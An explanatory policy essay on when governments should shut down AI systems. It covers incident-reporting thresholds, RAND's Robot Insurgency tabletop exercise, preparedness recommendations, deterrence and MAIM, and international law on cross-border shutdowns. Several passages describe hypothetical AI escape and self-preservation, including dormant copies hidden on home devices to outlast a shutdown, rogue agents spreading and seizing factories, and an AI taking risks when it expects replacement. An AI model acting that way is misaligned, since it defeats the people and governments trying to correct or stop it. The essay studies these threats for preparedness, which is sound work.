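Some laws make early action less likely because companies don't have to report an incident until it has done harm. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) used ten real and constructed cases to test rules for deciding which AI incidents need international attention. They found that the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 mostly require confirmed harm. Under SB 53, the removal of a model's weights from a company's control counts as a critical incident only if it leads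 to death, injury or property damage, and by then the weights could be on thousands of machines.

Gomez and colleagues would act before harm is confirmed if three conditions hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the risk and the resulting harm. They compare this to the rule that countries must report any case of smallpox to the World Health Organization, without waiting for an outbreak. Reporting an incident is much less disruptive than shutting anything down, so the threshold for it can be far lower.

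The cost of a shutdown is also uncertain when officials order it, because they don't know how long it will have to last. Gruetzemacher suggests that an AI that expected a shutdown might leave dormant copies on home devices and wait for people to reconnect the devices. A shutdown planned for a week could then have to last a month.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise put some of these decisions to people who might have to make them. Smith and colleagues ran it four times over two months starting in spring 2025, with different participants each time. Of the 50 participants, seven were current or former top government officials, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Each group played the president's senior national security advisers in a two-hour meeting, without preparation.

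In the first turn, a cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupts much of the United States, and there are reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the advisers learn that the attackers are AI agents that no one controls. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories. They do not communicate, and their motives are unknown.

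The participants' advice in the first turn depended on whom they suspected. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action, for instance around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly prepare to fight China while asking for its help, so a wrong guess might have started a war or given the AI another week to spread.

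The formula assumes that officials know what they are fighting, so it doesn't account for this kind of mistake. Participants dealt with this by looking for measures that would help no matter who was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of essential services and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Isolating a data centre helps against both a foreign army's hackers and a rogue AI, so officials can justify it by the combined probability of the two.

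In all four runs, participants doubted that the government could shut down vulnerable systems on a large scale. They wanted to know which systems they could turn off separately, which they should unplug first and what the side effects would be. In the second turn, they discussed attacks on the AI ranging from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Many thought an effective response might be almost impossible by then. Participants in two runs also disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines, since frightened people might destroy equipment the country needed.

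The exercise is weak evidence of what a real government would do, because two-thirds of the participants were analysts and nobody would be voted out of office or lose a relative because of their advice. It is better evidence of what decision-makers would want to know. A government could collect most of that information in advance, including the side effects of turning off a water company's computers.

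### What to decide beforehand

Another RAND study found that nobody had set a clear threshold for treating a loss of control over an AI as an emergency. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, also report that governments and companies disagree about which abilities and warning signs matter. They recommend settling several things before an emergency:

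- Governments and developers should agree on what counts as loss of control and how to detect it.
- Developers should decide who raises an alarm and to whom, and practise doing it.
- Governments should set up ways for companies to report incidents, and protect employees who report their own company.
- Governments, companies and safety institutes should arrange how to coordinate across borders.
- Developers should prepare containment measures that are fast and flexible.

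Based on the break-even formula, it would help to list each containment measure with its estimated cost and the share of the risk it would probably remove. Officials can estimate both roughly by running trials in advance, so that during an emergency they would mainly have to estimate p.

European officials ran into the problem of missing thresholds in simulated crises a year later. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet ministers. Their government had funded a leading AI model that criminals were using for cyberattacks on a huge scale. Without agreed triggers, the officials spent time debating whether this was a national crisis instead of responding to it. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of the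 risks, and negotiations with other countries were too slow to help.

In September 2025, a Chinese national standards committee issued a guide to emergency response for generative AI services, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). Following such a guide is harder than issuing one, but it gives companies and officials procedures to rehearse.

### Would the threat of a shutdown change anything?

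If others believe that a government will accept the cost of a shutdown, they may act in ways that make one unnecessary. Companies are the easiest to influence. Suppose a company earns $100 million a day and expects a 10% chance that regulators will stop its service for 30 days because of poor safeguards. Its expected loss is $300 million, so it has reason to spend up to that amount on better safeguards. If it thinks regulators would never stop a service so many people depend on, the threat gives it no reason to spend anything. Shamir and colleagues' participants faced an especially awkward version of this problem, because acting against the company meant admitting that their own government had backed the wrong project.

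It is less clear whether the threat could influence an AI. Gruetzemacher argues that a country that could survive a shutdown would be more willing to order one, and that an AI planning to seize control would have to take this into account. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) is more sceptical, because deterrence works on an opponent that notices threats, weighs what it could lose and changes its behaviour, and an uncontrolled AI may not make decisions in this way. The threat could even backfire. Gruetzemacher notes that an AI that expects people to replace it soon might take large risks.

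*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses bargaining theory to work out how large the threat would have to be. In the model, people and an AI divide the world's resources. If the AI no longer needs people and doesn't care about them, people can end up better off than before AI only if they can destroy a larger share of its potential output than the share of resources they need to match their old standard of living. For example, if AI made resources five times as productive in human hands, people would need a fifth of them, so they would have to be able to destroy more than a fifth of the AI's potential output.

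Mohseni assumes that this becomes harder as AI improves, because a given amount of damage matters less to a system that produces more. A side that is growing stronger also can't credibly promise to keep today's terms, so the other side may prefer to act while it still can. This is an argument for being ready early, but in the model the damage occurs automatically if bargaining fails, whereas a real government would have to choose to inflict it on its own citizens as well.

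Rival governments would need a different kind of reassurance, because each would fear being the only one to shut down. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use advanced AI to overpower them. The United States could send costly signals, which are actions an insincere government would be unwilling to take, or it could make it difficult or impossible for itself to use AI in that way. A government could adapt both methods to a shutdown, for instance by stopping its own largest data centres first and letting foreign inspectors watch.

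A government could also threaten to sabotage a rival's AI. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a scheme in which countries deter one another from building AI systems that threaten their survival. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that the limits are unclear and hard to monitor, and that sabotage might not stop the work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) expects such a scheme to be temporary and to risk escalation, but argues that an unrestrained race would also raise this risk. Threatening sabotage doesn't help much once an AI is loose in several countries, because each government would need the others' help to find the copies.

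### Who may order a shutdown that harms other countries?

A country may cut its own international connections, even if this hurts its neighbours. The constitution of the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, lets each member country suspend international service completely or in part, including traffic that only passes through its territory. It must notify the other members immediately. Member countries accept no responsibility to users for damages, so one where many undersea cables come ashore could disconnect millions of foreigners without owing them compensation under these rules.

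These rules don't let one country switch off networks in another. A government that did so by hacking might claim necessity, a defence in international law for a state facing a grave and imminent danger. The usual statement of the rule, which the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, requires that the action be the only way to protect an essential interest and that it not seriously impair an essential interest of other states. A global shutdown would almost certainly fail the second condition, though its defenders could argue that the AI threatened everyone's essential interests even more.

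The UN Security Council has the broadest authority. Article 41 of the UN Charter lets it require members to interrupt communications in response to a threat to peace. The Council has used the article for sanctions against states and armed groups, but never against a computer program. Any of its five permanent members could veto such an order. Chatham House, a London think tank, suggests preparing procedures that existing international organisations can use without waiting for states to agree. These could speed up warnings and technical help, but they wouldn't give anyone the power to disconnect an unwilling country.

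Countries could disagree about a shutdown even if they agreed on every number in the formula. Suppose a country would bear 5% of the cost of the first global shutdown but suffer 25% of the damage from the catastrophe. Counting only its own interests, it should support the shutdown once p is above 1.3%. By the same reasoning, a country that would bear 25% of the cost and 5% of the damage should wait until p reaches 33%. Compensation could reduce the disagreement, but the countries would probably have to agree on it before the emergency.

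### The case for early stops, and its limits

The strongest case for early shutdowns is that they are most effective, because there are fewer copies to find, and do little harm if they prove unnecessary, because people haven't yet come to depend on the system. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidents among fast-moving AI systems, like those that halt stock trading or shut down a nuclear reactor. People can reset them quickly, and he thinks governments and companies could introduce them now with little political difficulty.

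But even cheap shutdowns become expensive if there are enough of them. The targeted shutdown in the first table breaks even when p is about 0.3%. If officials acted every time p reached that level, about 299 of every 300 shutdowns would be unnecessary, and the 300 together would cost three years of world output. Gomez and colleagues warn that some harms from AI are continuous, so a rule triggered by their presence would be triggered constantly and become meaningless. They propose responding instead to abnormal changes in the rate or severity of harm, as banks do with fraud.

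Each false alarm can also make the next shutdown less effective. Suppose that after each, a tenth of the remaining participants find a way around the system, perhaps by moving their work to a country without one. After seven false alarms, a shutdown that used to remove 30% of the risk would remove about 14%, and the break-even probability would have doubled. Voters might abolish the system before then.

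People may even behave more dangerously because they expect a stop. China introduced automatic trading halts on its stock markets in January 2016. The halts closed the markets early on two of the first four trading days, and regulators then suspended them. Many investors had apparently rushed to sell before a halt could prevent them. Companies that expected an AI shutdown might hurry to finish risky work or copy their models to places less likely to be shut down.

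These objections apply much less to very small shutdowns. Pausing one agent for an hour might cost its owner a few hundred dollars, and the owner could restart it if nothing was wrong. A company could do this thousands of times a year without losing public support, and reserve shutting down a whole data centre for the few cases in which pausing the agent failed.
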